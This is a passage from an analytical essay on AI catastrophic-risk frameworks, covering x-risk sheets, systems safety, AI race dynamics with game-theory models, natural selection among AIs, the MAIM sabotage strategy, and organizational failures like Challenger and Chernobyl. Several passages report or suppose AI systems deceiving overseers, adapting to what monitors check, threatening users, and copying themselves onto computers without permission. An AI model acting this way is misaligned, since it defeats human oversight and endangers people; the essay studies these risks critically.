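Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a form, the "x-risk sheet", with fifteen questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. The questions cover which hazards the work reduces directly, which contributing factors it improves, and how it might prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Researchers are also asked whether the work makes AI more capable in general. Another question brings competition into the assessment of purely technical methods, because it is about whether the method strongly trades off against intelligence or economic value. If it does, Hendrycks and Mazeika warn, companies may not use it unless regulations force them to.

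Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, two of which they had co-written. For adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool by attacking it during training, they ticked the box about competitive pressure. The method reduced accuracy and made training more expensive, and most image classifiers in use did without it. For Neural Cleanse, which finds hidden backdoors in a model, they noted that reliable detection might lead militaries to trust AI more and put it into weapons. That is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since a successful safety tool would change what governments want to do. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought the benefits outweighed this risk, because militaries already had strong reasons to build AI weapons.

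Hendrycks's group began adding the sheets to its own papers. One of the first papers to include one seems to have been *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which tried out the forecasting test suggested in the 2021 list. The researchers collected thousands of questions from forecasting tournaments, and the best model answered 65% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

A forum commenter thought this paper's sheet showed what was wrong with the idea. The sheets reminded the commenter of the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, after they have decided what to do. The commenter had spent about two years building a forecasting platform for AI questions and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. Almost any AI paper could claim some remote benefit, so the sheets might encourage "safetywashing", or presenting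 ordinary AI work as safety work.

Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks and posts as ThomasW, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they would exploit vague conversations and blog posts more. Without a sheet, the researchers could have told funders that their paper helped with safety, and critics would have had nothing specific to dispute. Woodside wanted sheets only from researchers who claimed to work on safety or asked for safety funding, and conceded that if funders only looked at the ticked boxes, "no x-risk sheet can save them".

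The commenter's criticism partly proves Woodside's point, since the sheet gave a skeptic something definite to attack. It also shows how much the form depends on knowledgeable readers. There is little evidence that researchers outside Hendrycks's circle adopted the form, though the announcement for the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, at a leading ML conference, offered $50,000 for good explanations of how a paper related to existential risk.

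### If everything contributes, what should a researcher do first?

A theory with so many contributing factors makes it easy to justify almost any project. To narrow the choice, Hendrycks and Mazeika advised individual researchers to weigh importance, neglectedness and tractability together, and warned them not to reject a problem just because other people already work on it. They also wanted safety research to improve safety more than it improves general capabilities. A researcher would measure both, for example by checking whether a new anomaly detector performs better than expected from the model's ordinary accuracy alone.

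That second test is useful for a detector, but no comparable test exists for safety culture. Researchers who work on safety culture therefore can't measure whether their indirect work helps, even though they most need a way to check.

Hendrycks and Woodside recommended that the field spread its effort, as an investor diversifies a portfolio. They thought AI safety had focused too heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, while most progress came from other kinds of deep learning. A commenter answered that investors diversify because they will accept lower average returns for less variation, whereas people trying to prevent extinction should want the largest expected reduction in its probability. Diversifying can still be right if each extra researcher on a problem adds less than the one before, but in a tiny field each may add more at first.

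Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that safety factors multiply, so none should be neglected. A perfect technical solution, for example, achieves nothing if the leading company refuses to use it. The factors in the risk equation also multiply, but eliminating any one of them eliminates the risk, so a researcher might reasonably work only on the one that is easiest to eliminate. The two arguments are compatible only because nobody expects to reduce any factor to zero, and neither can be used to decide where another year of research would do the most good.

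The danger of indirect reasoning came up in the same forum discussion. A former policy trainee in the European Parliament had met many people who justified their jobs by second-order effects, such as building the field or gaining influence, and thought everyone should be very skeptical of work with no promising direct effect. ThomasW replied that second-order effects are often very large, and gave the example of a billionaire who had come to fund AI safety research by starting a cryptocurrency exchange. This was presumably Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 and a jury later convicted him of fraud, so the indirect effects were large but included some that hardly anyone had foreseen.

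### Systems that may outthink their operators

Safety engineers learned their lessons from machines that don't try to outwit people, and readers of the *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts doubted that those lessons would apply to an AI more intelligent than its operators. One argued that systems theory improves safety by trial and error, but a misaligned AI could kill everyone on the first error. The reader also pointed out that the theory puts a more competent controller in charge of a less competent one, which might mean putting the AI in charge.

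Hendrycks and Woodside gave part of an answer in the posts. Complex systems that work usually grow out of simple systems that work, so researchers should make today's models safe and scale them up carefully. But they also warned that a large system doesn't behave like a smaller version of itself. If new abilities appear suddenly, experience with the small version may not be enough.

Hendrycks and Mazeika defended their approach partly by criticizing some researchers' hope of designing an AI that would be completely safe in theory. They argued that people usually find out how a complex system fails by using and testing it, and that a plan for a perfectly safe AI would not help a government facing an earlier crisis. They acknowledged that abstract work can clarify goals and reveal possible failures. A later AI safety textbook supports the same position. The conclusion of its chapter on complex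 systems calls AI safety a "wicked problem" that needs continuing effort, rather than a puzzle that somebody can solve once.

Even in cryptography, where mathematicians can prove things about codes, proofs don't guarantee security. ThomasW pointed out that RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the assumption that nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers. A proof also doesn't prevent an employee from losing the key.

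These replies show that proofs aren't enough, but leave open whether engineering is. The 2023 essay *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* argues that the usual engineering tools of reliability, modularity and redundancy may fail in systems that adapt. The US Constitution separates the branches of government, for example, but over time each branch has found ways to extend its power. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended several similar tools, including redundancy and the separation of duties. An AI that learns what its overseers check could adapt in the same way.

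Leveson's theory at least helps to describe the problem. A controller has to observe the system and understand it, and a deceptive AI prevents both. Hendrycks and Mazeika compared this to Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests. Regulators eventually caught the company, but it was no more intelligent than they were. The theory therefore seems most reliable when applied to people. As long as people run AI companies, understaffed safety teams and rushed managers will be dangerous for familiar reasons, whether or not the theory applies well to a superintelligence.

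### Dobbe's criticism from the same tradition

Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who had earlier worked with Raji on the 2016 list's blind spots, published the chapter on Leveson in January 2022, five months before the guide. Hendrycks and Mazeika didn't cite it. They used Leveson's work to broaden AI safety research, while Dobbe used it to argue that the field had been wrong to start by concentrating on the model's objectives, data and parameters.

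The difference is clearest on reliability. Leveson's first lesson in Dobbe's chapter is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Software can do exactly what its programmers intended and still cause an accident, because they intended the wrong thing. Leveson traced nearly all serious software accidents over two decades to faulty requirements rather than coding errors. She also doubted that probabilities were the best way to understand risk, but Hendrycks and Mazeika adopted her account of organizations alongside a probabilistic measure of reliability. They can answer that their nines may describe the success of the whole system, including its staff. But engineers usually measure the reliability of components, and a researcher could spend years adding nines to a detector's reliability without helping the staff in the example above.

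Leveson also defines a hazard more strictly, as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. Designers can then forbid that state and make somebody responsible for preventing it. In the risk equation, by contrast, a hazard is something to reduce, with no one in particular responsible for reducing it.

Dobbe applied the theory to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes. The authorities had used a system that classified people by risk. By Dobbe's account, it relied on illegitimate information, and nobody had accounted for what a false accusation would do to a family. A more accurate classifier might have led to fewer false accusations, but the families still wrongly accused would have needed a fair way to appeal. Dobbe thought an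 analysis that included the families' health and finances would have led to such a safeguard.

Dobbe acknowledged that applying these methods to AI was not straightforward, and the chapter's cases don't test whether the methods would have prevented the harm. The cases do suggest using systems theory to decide whether to use an AI system at all, which the guide barely discusses. Dobbe also wanted the people whom a system might harm to have a say in its design, because whoever sets the boundaries of a safety analysis gains power over what counts as a danger. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that policy could help prevent AI weapons but was "outside the scope of this document". Their guide names regulation, leadership and competition as causes of accidents, but the twelve research problems it offers are all in machine learning.

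## Why did the 2023 overview treat the AI race as a source of catastrophe in its own right?

In their 2022 guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika mentioned competition as one of many factors that make accidents more likely. A year later, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it its own chapter. They described an AI race as competitive pressure that could lead people to deploy AI unsafely, "despite this being in no one's best interest". They labelled this kind of cause "environmental/structural", a kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe had distinguished from accidents and misuse.

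### The military race

Lethal autonomous weapons find, choose and kill people without a soldier giving the order. Hendrycks and colleagues thought militaries were already moving toward them. In 2020, an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, and a drone in Libya probably attacked retreating forces with no human in control. In 2021, Israel used a swarm of AI-guided drones in combat. Such weapons could make wars more likely, because leaders who send machines don't have to justify the deaths of their own soldiers.

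An aggressive country could do all of this without a rival, so this part of the danger is closer to misuse. The argument about competition depends on speed. An army that waits for human decisions is slower than one that doesn't, so each side hands more decisions to AI because the other side might. Battles then move faster, which gives both sides a reason to hand over still more, until no commander can follow what is happening.

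Automatic retaliation is the most dangerous step. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. If rival countries automated their defenses, a false alarm could set off a similar exchange of attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues called a "flash war". The stock market soon recovered, and US regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading, but nobody has the authority to impose a pause on two hostile militaries.

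The overview contrasts this with the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose computers reported incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that a nuclear counterstrike would have been likely if he had passed the warning on. That is hard to know, since his superiors might have doubted the warning too, but an automated system would have left no time for anyone to question it.

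AI could also help hackers hide their identity. A country might then suffer a damaging cyberattack, blame the wrong government and retaliate against it.

### Extinction or defeat

Hendrycks and colleagues used a hypothetical example to explain why leaders would accept such dangers. In it, military leaders believe that more autonomous weapons would bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could end in human extinction, but that holding back would bring a 99% chance of losing a war. Rational leaders might choose the 10% risk.

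Whether they should take the gamble depends on how bad defeat is compared with extinction, which the example leaves open. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of *d*, holding back has an expected loss of 0.99*d*. The gamble is worth taking if defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. A government that expects defeat to destroy its country could easily believe it is that bad.

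The example has only one decision-maker, so it doesn't describe a race. The following extension to two states is not in the overview, and the added numbers are illustrative. Each state can automate its weapons or refrain. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of defeat. If only one automates, it has a 1% chance of defeat and its rival has a 99% chance. Each state that automates adds an independent 10% risk of extinction. For each state, extinction counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of 0.5.

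If neither automates, each has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both automate, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and each has an expected loss of 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.39. If only one automates, its expected loss is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.10, and its rival's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.55.

| | State B refrains | State B automates |
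|---|---|---|
| **State A refrains** | A loses 0.25, B loses 0.25 | A loses 0.55, B loses 0.10 |
| **State A automates** | A loses 0.10, B loses 0.55 | A loses 0.39, B loses 0.39 |

State A loses less if it automates, whether State B automates (0.39 instead of 0.55) or not (0.10 instead of 0.25). The same is true for B. Both therefore automate and lose 0.39 each, when they would have lost 0.25 each if neither had automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known kind of collective action problem. Humanity as a whole gains nothing from the added risk, because one of the two states will lose the war anyway if they both survive to fight it.

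The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each automating state brought a risk of extinction above about 33%, neither would automate, whatever the other did. Between about 25% and 33%, each would do what it expected the other to do. If the risk stayed at 10% but the loss from defeat were below about 0.18, neither would automate. A leader who badly underestimates the risk may still automate in any of these cases.

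The example also assumes that each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. If each could watch the other and copy it immediately, neither could stay ahead by automating alone. The only realistic outcomes would be 0.25 each and 0.39 each, so both states would have a good reason to refrain from automating.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In an older model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), competitors can give up some safety without giving up all of it. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where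 *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but its AI is also a little more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance when

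*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity instead, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and teams take full precautions even though they are still competing. This can't happen in the two-state example, where automation always brings an overwhelming advantage. In the older model, a race is most dangerous when taking risks is what wins it. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that careful AI developers would be slower and might lose to careless ones, but didn't estimate how much time carelessness saves.

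Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, whether or not it also learns its rival's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leading team that knows its rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. This counts against the hope in *Pragmatic AI Safety* that better forecasts of rivals' progress would slow companies down.

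The model leaves out agreements between teams and assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are. Still, it suggests ways to help besides asking everyone to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, merging teams and favoring kinds of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

### The corporate race

When Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today." Within weeks, Bing's chatbot had threatened to harm users. Hendrycks and colleagues also quoted an internal email in which the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later.

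The Bing launch did little lasting harm, so the overview used examples from older industries to show how bad the consequences could be. In the 1960s, Ford was losing American customers to foreign carmakers and planned to produce a new car, the Pinto, in only 25 months. Its gas tank was near the rear bumper and could explode in a collision. Several people burned to death, and a jury found Ford liable. Competition with Airbus contributed to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people after the owner cut spending on maintenance and training.

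The Pinto fits the argument well, because Ford was trying to get a product out before it lost more customers. Bhopal is a weaker example, because the company was saving money as profits fell, which a business with no competitors might also do. Since Hendrycks and colleagues chose only disasters, their examples can't show how often competition makes products more dangerous.

Competition sometimes makes technologies safer. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich pointed out in *The Selfish Machine?* that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and a bad accident can ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and led to expensive settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap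 reactors would erode standards.

Boudry and Friederich credited this partly to regulation and liability laws, and acknowledged that AI would be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and even its designers don't understand how it works. Airlines and AI companies also have different incentives. A passenger who fears a crash can choose another airline, but a customer who switches to a safer chatbot is still exposed to the risks from other companies' AI. Nor could any court make a company pay for human extinction. So competition may well make AI products more pleasant and reliable for customers without reducing the largest risks to everybody else.

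Competition also encourages companies to replace people with AI. The overview describes a company that starts by letting AI write emails, then gives it whole departments because rivals have done so. Business becomes too fast for people to follow, so they hand over more decisions and gradually lose the skills to take them back. AI could take over AI research too. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined 10,000 copies of an AI that does research, each working a hundred times faster than a human, making decades of progress in a few months. People might come to depend on AI even without a race, but a race puts any company that holds back at a disadvantage.

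After describing these pressures, Hendrycks and colleagues called a failure to end the races through cooperation "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". They gave no probability and didn't compare this cause with the other three sources of catastrophe. Their judgement is more plausible if a race also makes those three more likely. If a company skips a test because of a rival and its AI then escapes control, one could blame either the AI or the race. Blaming the race implies that fixing this one AI wouldn't be enough, because the next company would have the same reason to skip the test.

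### Natural selection among AIs

The chapter's last argument is about what competition might do to the AI systems themselves. It summarizes a paper by Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection takes place wherever three conditions are met:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. They pass on their characteristics to later generations.
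3. Some variants spread faster than others.

Developers make many different AI systems, base new models on successful old ones and imitate their rivals, and some systems spread much more widely than others. Hendrycks concluded that natural selection, which doesn't require genes, would apply to AI and would tend to favor selfish behavior, as it does in most of nature.

In one example, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others only tell them not to get caught. The less restricted agents have more options, so they tend to do better, and more companies adopt them. A responsible developer can build a well-behaved AI but can't stop others from outcompeting it. This process could be very fast, since many generations of AI might pass in minutes.

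The overview added that companies have little freedom to choose safer AI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later concluded that it had to sell products too.

Hendrycks and colleagues used "selfish" unusually broadly, for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense, even if the AI has no concept of humans. An AI that takes over someone's job is selfish in this sense, as was the power loom when it replaced weavers. It takes a further argument to show that such an AI would lie to its owners or resist being switched off.

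Boudry and Friederich made a related objection. They accepted that AI could meet Lewontin's conditions but pointed out that dog breeding does too. Breeders made many dogs gentle and obedient by choosing which ones reproduced. AI developers also choose which systems to copy and release, and they usually want helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich called this domestication, and thought Hendrycks had started with a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then drawn conclusions that follow only from blind selection in the wild.

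They agreed that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. They also warned that domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army could breed AI for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting. If it does so because a rival army is doing the same, the two are in a race, whether or not the process counts as evolution. The domestication argument therefore weakens Hendrycks's prediction about what AI systems will be like, but it doesn't solve the two-state dilemma.

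The debate continued in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. They feared that AI was moving toward the ecosystem kind. They also doubted the comparison with farm animals, because people bred those for things like milk and fur, while developers breed AI for intelligence, the trait that has allowed people to control animals.

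In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that chess computers had far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. The comparison is weak because, as Boudry and Friederich had themselves noted, a chess program has no model of itself or of how people trained it. Boudry's stronger reply was that companies have retrained AI models that behaved deceptively, so deception has been a disadvantage so far.

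That only works for deception that people notice. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, and tests of behavior can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems broke into computers and copied themselves without permission. Boudry thought some AI would probably go feral eventually, but he expected a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of humanity.

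A statement about *Evolvable AI* from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research recommended that human control over AI reproduction be "absolute and complete". Competition makes such control difficult. If AI could design better AI faster than people can check it, a company or country that insisted on checking would fall behind one that didn't.

### Does talk of a race help to create one?

If leaders hear that a rival is racing, they have a reason to hurry, even if the report is wrong. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The United States was ahead, but the warnings helped to justify building more missiles.

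The two-state example suggests that such talk matters most when each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If each state that automated brought a 30% risk of extinction, each would refrain as long as it trusted the other to refrain, so a false rumor that one was automating could start a real race. At the original 10% risk, both would automate regardless of what they heard.

In defense of the overview, keeping quiet about the race wouldn't remove the incentives behind it, and governments can't easily negotiate an end to something they refuse to discuss. Hendrycks and colleagues also described a race that nobody should want to join, and warned that AIs would win it, rather than any company or country. But a politician can repeat the claim that there is a race without repeating that warning.

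### From coordination to sabotage

The remedies that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2023 were mostly cooperative. Regulation would hold all companies to the same standards, so that careful ones didn't lose business to careless ones. International agreements would do the same for countries, and would work best with verification and enforcement. Governments might eventually have to take control of general-purpose AI, perhaps by developing it together, as they do with particle physics at CERN. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this would merge all the teams into one with nobody to race against. The overview also recommended better cyberdefense and human control of nuclear launches. It says little about how to persuade countries that distrust each other to sign an agreement.

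Two years later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a much less friendly approach. Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI. They thought a voluntary pause would fail because militaries want the abilities that make AI dangerous and nobody could check who had stopped. They mentioned a "CERN for AI" only briefly, noting that it had attracted less interest from policymakers. They also opposed an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first, since China would see the enormous facility and wouldn't wait for it to succeed.

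Their alternative was Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start. In the two-state example, if State B can reliably disable State A's project, A loses the advantage of automating alone and can't get from 0.25 to 0.10.

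Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a series of increasingly serious attacks. A state would begin by spying on a rival, and might then secretly damage its training runs, such as by having insiders tamper with the data. After that it could openly hack the power or cooling systems of the rival's datacenter, and could eventually bomb it. Building the datacenter underground would give limited protection, because construction could take three to five times as long and insiders could still sabotage it.

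They argued that this standoff already existed by default but had to be maintained. They said states should make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build datacenters away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. AI inspectors might one day check a facility without revealing its secrets. The standoff was meant to be temporary and to allow time for such arrangements.

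The most serious criticisms concern stability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agreed that threats of sabotage might be the default but noted that each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) pointed out that better surveillance and security might make secret sabotage and hacking much harder. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a state would have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and starting a war.

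Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage hard to notice. But sabotage won't deter a government that mistakes it for bad luck, and a government may retaliate if it thinks an ordinary training failure was sabotage. The 2023 overview had warned that cyberattacks of unknown origin could start wars in this way.

The strategy also does little about races between companies in the same country, since the American and Chinese governments would be deterring each other. It encourages both states to compete in making AI chips at home and adopting AI-enabled weapons. A government could easily use this advice to justify racing faster while ignoring the advice about restraint.

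Even so, the strategy mostly keeps the structural diagnosis. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still assumed that sensible governments could be drawn into catastrophe, and warned that leaders might "risk omnicide or lose". They compared the double-digit risks that such leaders might accept with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic bomb test. He would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, about 33,000 times lower than the 10% in the earlier example. They also insisted that managing AI was "not primarily a technical challenge". They no longer treated trust as the starting point, and instead tried to remove the advantage of racing. But a system of threats can itself become a structural risk, as the mobilization plans of 1914 did.

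### Secrecy and diplomacy

Competition has already affected what AI companies reveal. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware and training method. OpenAI gave both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. Withholding these details may have been responsible, since helping rivals catch up could make the race worse, but it also left the public with less evidence about a possible danger.

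Such secrecy also makes deterrence by sabotage harder. If a company keeps these details from everyone outside it, a foreign government relying on spies may struggle to judge when a project has become threatening enough to attack.

Governments have been more willing to talk than a simple prisoner's dilemma would predict. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as the 2023 overview had recommended.

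If both countries keep that promise, a flash war between them is less likely to become nuclear. But the agreement covered only nuclear weapons and included no way to check compliance, so each government still has to wonder whether the other is automating in secret.

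## Why is organizational failure a separate source of catastrophe?

In the fourth chapter of their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that AI could cause a catastrophe even if governments and companies ended the AI race, because an organization with no rivals can still make a fatal mistake. They called this organizational risk, meaning the chance that human error, poor procedures or a weak safety culture in the organizations that build or run AI leads to disaster. Their case for treating it separately from the race rests largely on the historical claim that catastrophes occur "even when competitive pressures are low".

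### Four disasters and a flipped sign

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart about 73 seconds after launch, killing everyone on board. NASA had excellent engineers and strong reasons to want the flight to succeed. The space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by then, so Hendrycks and colleagues blamed errors of judgment and insufficient precautions rather than competition.

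They gave three more examples. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A month later, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, killing at least 66 people. In April 1986, an ill-prepared night shift at the Chernobyl nuclear plant mishandled a safety test, and the reactor exploded.

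The chapter's AI example is much smaller. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text by maximizing a reward. While tidying the code, they accidentally flipped the reward's sign, so training now favored the text they most wanted to avoid. The model learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit writing, and nobody stopped it.

That misplaced minus sign harmed no one outside the company, but it illustrates organizational failure well because competition isn't needed to explain it. The same mistake could be far more serious in a system that controlled something important. Hendrycks and colleagues also worried about leaks, since anyone who gets hold of a model can copy it, and about researchers who deliberately train a model to be dangerous to study it.

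"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" argues that AI companies are in a worse position than the nuclear industry. Nuclear accidents still happen even though engineers understand the theory behind reactors and test their components under extreme conditions. AI developers can't fully explain how their systems work. Flaws can also stay hidden for years. Long after many people thought computers had mastered the board game Go, researchers found a strategy that let human amateurs consistently beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs.

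### Was NASA free of competitive pressure?

The official inquiries into Challenger make the historical claim hard to accept. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, failed. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had warned about the effect of cold weather on the seals.

According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), NASA's drive to reach 24 flights a year created pressure that "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". The committee accepted that Congress and the administration had added to this pressure by expecting "internationally competitive flight costs". NASA put productivity ahead of safety as it turned from a research agency into a "quasicompetitive business operation".

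According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, nine missions in 1985 had already strained the system, but NASA scheduled 15 for 1986 and had promised its customers punctual launches. Many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more, and technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. Officials held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors found O-ring damage in that shuttle's boosters too late for officials to consider it in the review.

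The commission also questioned all the key people in the launch decision and found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressured them to launch. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues in a narrow sense, but a schedule can influence engineers for years even if nobody contacts them the night before a launch.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years on the case and disagreed with much of the commission's account. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she says she began with the theory that managers had knowingly broken rules to stay on schedule. After more than a year, she examined the three most controversial alleged violations and found that NASA's rules had allowed all of them. For example, the commission thought managers had ignored a warning when they "waived" a launch constraint, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra review.

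Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct, and called the process behind it the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found unexpected O-ring damage after a flight, analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, it became easier to accept slightly more damage. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier assessments.

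Schedule pressure still matters in this explanation, mostly because it had shaped what everyone considered normal. Vaughan described a "culture of production" in which managers and engineers routinely traded safety against cost and time. NASA had to compete abroad for supremacy in space and at home for a share of the federal budget, and after deep budget cuts its leaders sped up launches to secure funding.

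Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have counted only the superpower race as competition. They acknowledged that NASA had come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety, but said in the next sentence that competitive pressure was absent.

### Quotas at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl plant was under pressure to meet production targets even though it had no competitor. As *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts, the Soviet leadership demanded that the nuclear industry build plants faster, and in its haste the industry ignored hazards and design flaws. On the day of the accident, the plant delayed the safety test for many hours to keep supplying power to factories with end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift that eventually ran the test didn't recognize how dangerous the reactor's condition had become.

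An article from the chemical engineers' institution IChemE suggests that the test might have gone safely if it had not been delayed from the day shift to the night shift. The test plan involved disabling most of the emergency shutdown systems. The plant had sent it to the regulator in January 1986, received no reply, and taken the silence as permission.

Hendrycks and colleagues put more emphasis on the night shift, and thought that someone with a "questioning attitude" might have prevented the explosion. Their account resembles the first international report, from 1986, which put most of the blame on the operators. Advisers to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, later revised that report because of new information. According to *Three Decades after Chernobyl*, the revision drew on two Soviet studies. One contradicted the earlier account of the operators' errors, and the other gave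 a new picture of the organization that designed the reactor. The revised report gave more weight to the design but still criticized the operators and the safety culture. Better questions from the night shift could have helped only to a limited extent, because the reactor already had faults.

The other two disasters fit the claim somewhat better. An electric utility like the one at Three Mile Island faces little competition for customers. Poor maintenance can cause a leak from any laboratory, although a Soviet military laboratory worked with anthrax largely because of rivalry between states.

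### What is left of the distinction

Hendrycks and colleagues may still be right to discuss organizations separately. Their examples support the weaker claim that dangerous haste doesn't have to come from a race. At NASA it came from Congress, and at Chernobyl it came from the Soviet leadership. An AI company without rivals would still have investors to satisfy and researchers impatient to see what the next model could do.

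An organization can also respond to the same pressure in different ways. In a chapter of *NASA Cultures* (2006), part of a NASA history book, Vaughan noted that NASA always stopped flying to fix a problem that clearly threatened to destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. It kept flying with O-ring damage because its engineers had come to regard that damage as tolerable.

The two official inquiries disagreed about why this misjudgment went uncorrected. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the launch decision didn't know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continuing opposition, and thought they probably wouldn't have launched if they had. The House Committee on Science and Technology replied that information about the faulty joint had reached every level of shuttle management, and it blamed years of poor technical decisions. Nobody had suggested grounding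 the fleet, and NASA had kept flying while it followed a 27-month plan to correct the problem. On either account, better judgment or better communication could have saved the crew without any change in the schedule.

But reforms inside an organization may not last if the pressure on it continues. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had seen foam damage since the first shuttle flight and come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan, who worked for the Columbia investigation, concluded that NASA had never fixed the causes of the Challenger disaster, including tight budgets and demanding schedules set partly by politicians.

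The distinction is therefore more useful for choosing remedies than for classifying disasters. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in their race chapter and the Challenger disaster in their organizational chapter, but each could almost have gone in the other. Dobbe reported that U.S. House investigators blamed the Boeing crashes on competition with Airbus, as well as on a culture of concealment and conflicts of interest between Boeing and its regulator.

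### Can careful organizations avoid disaster?

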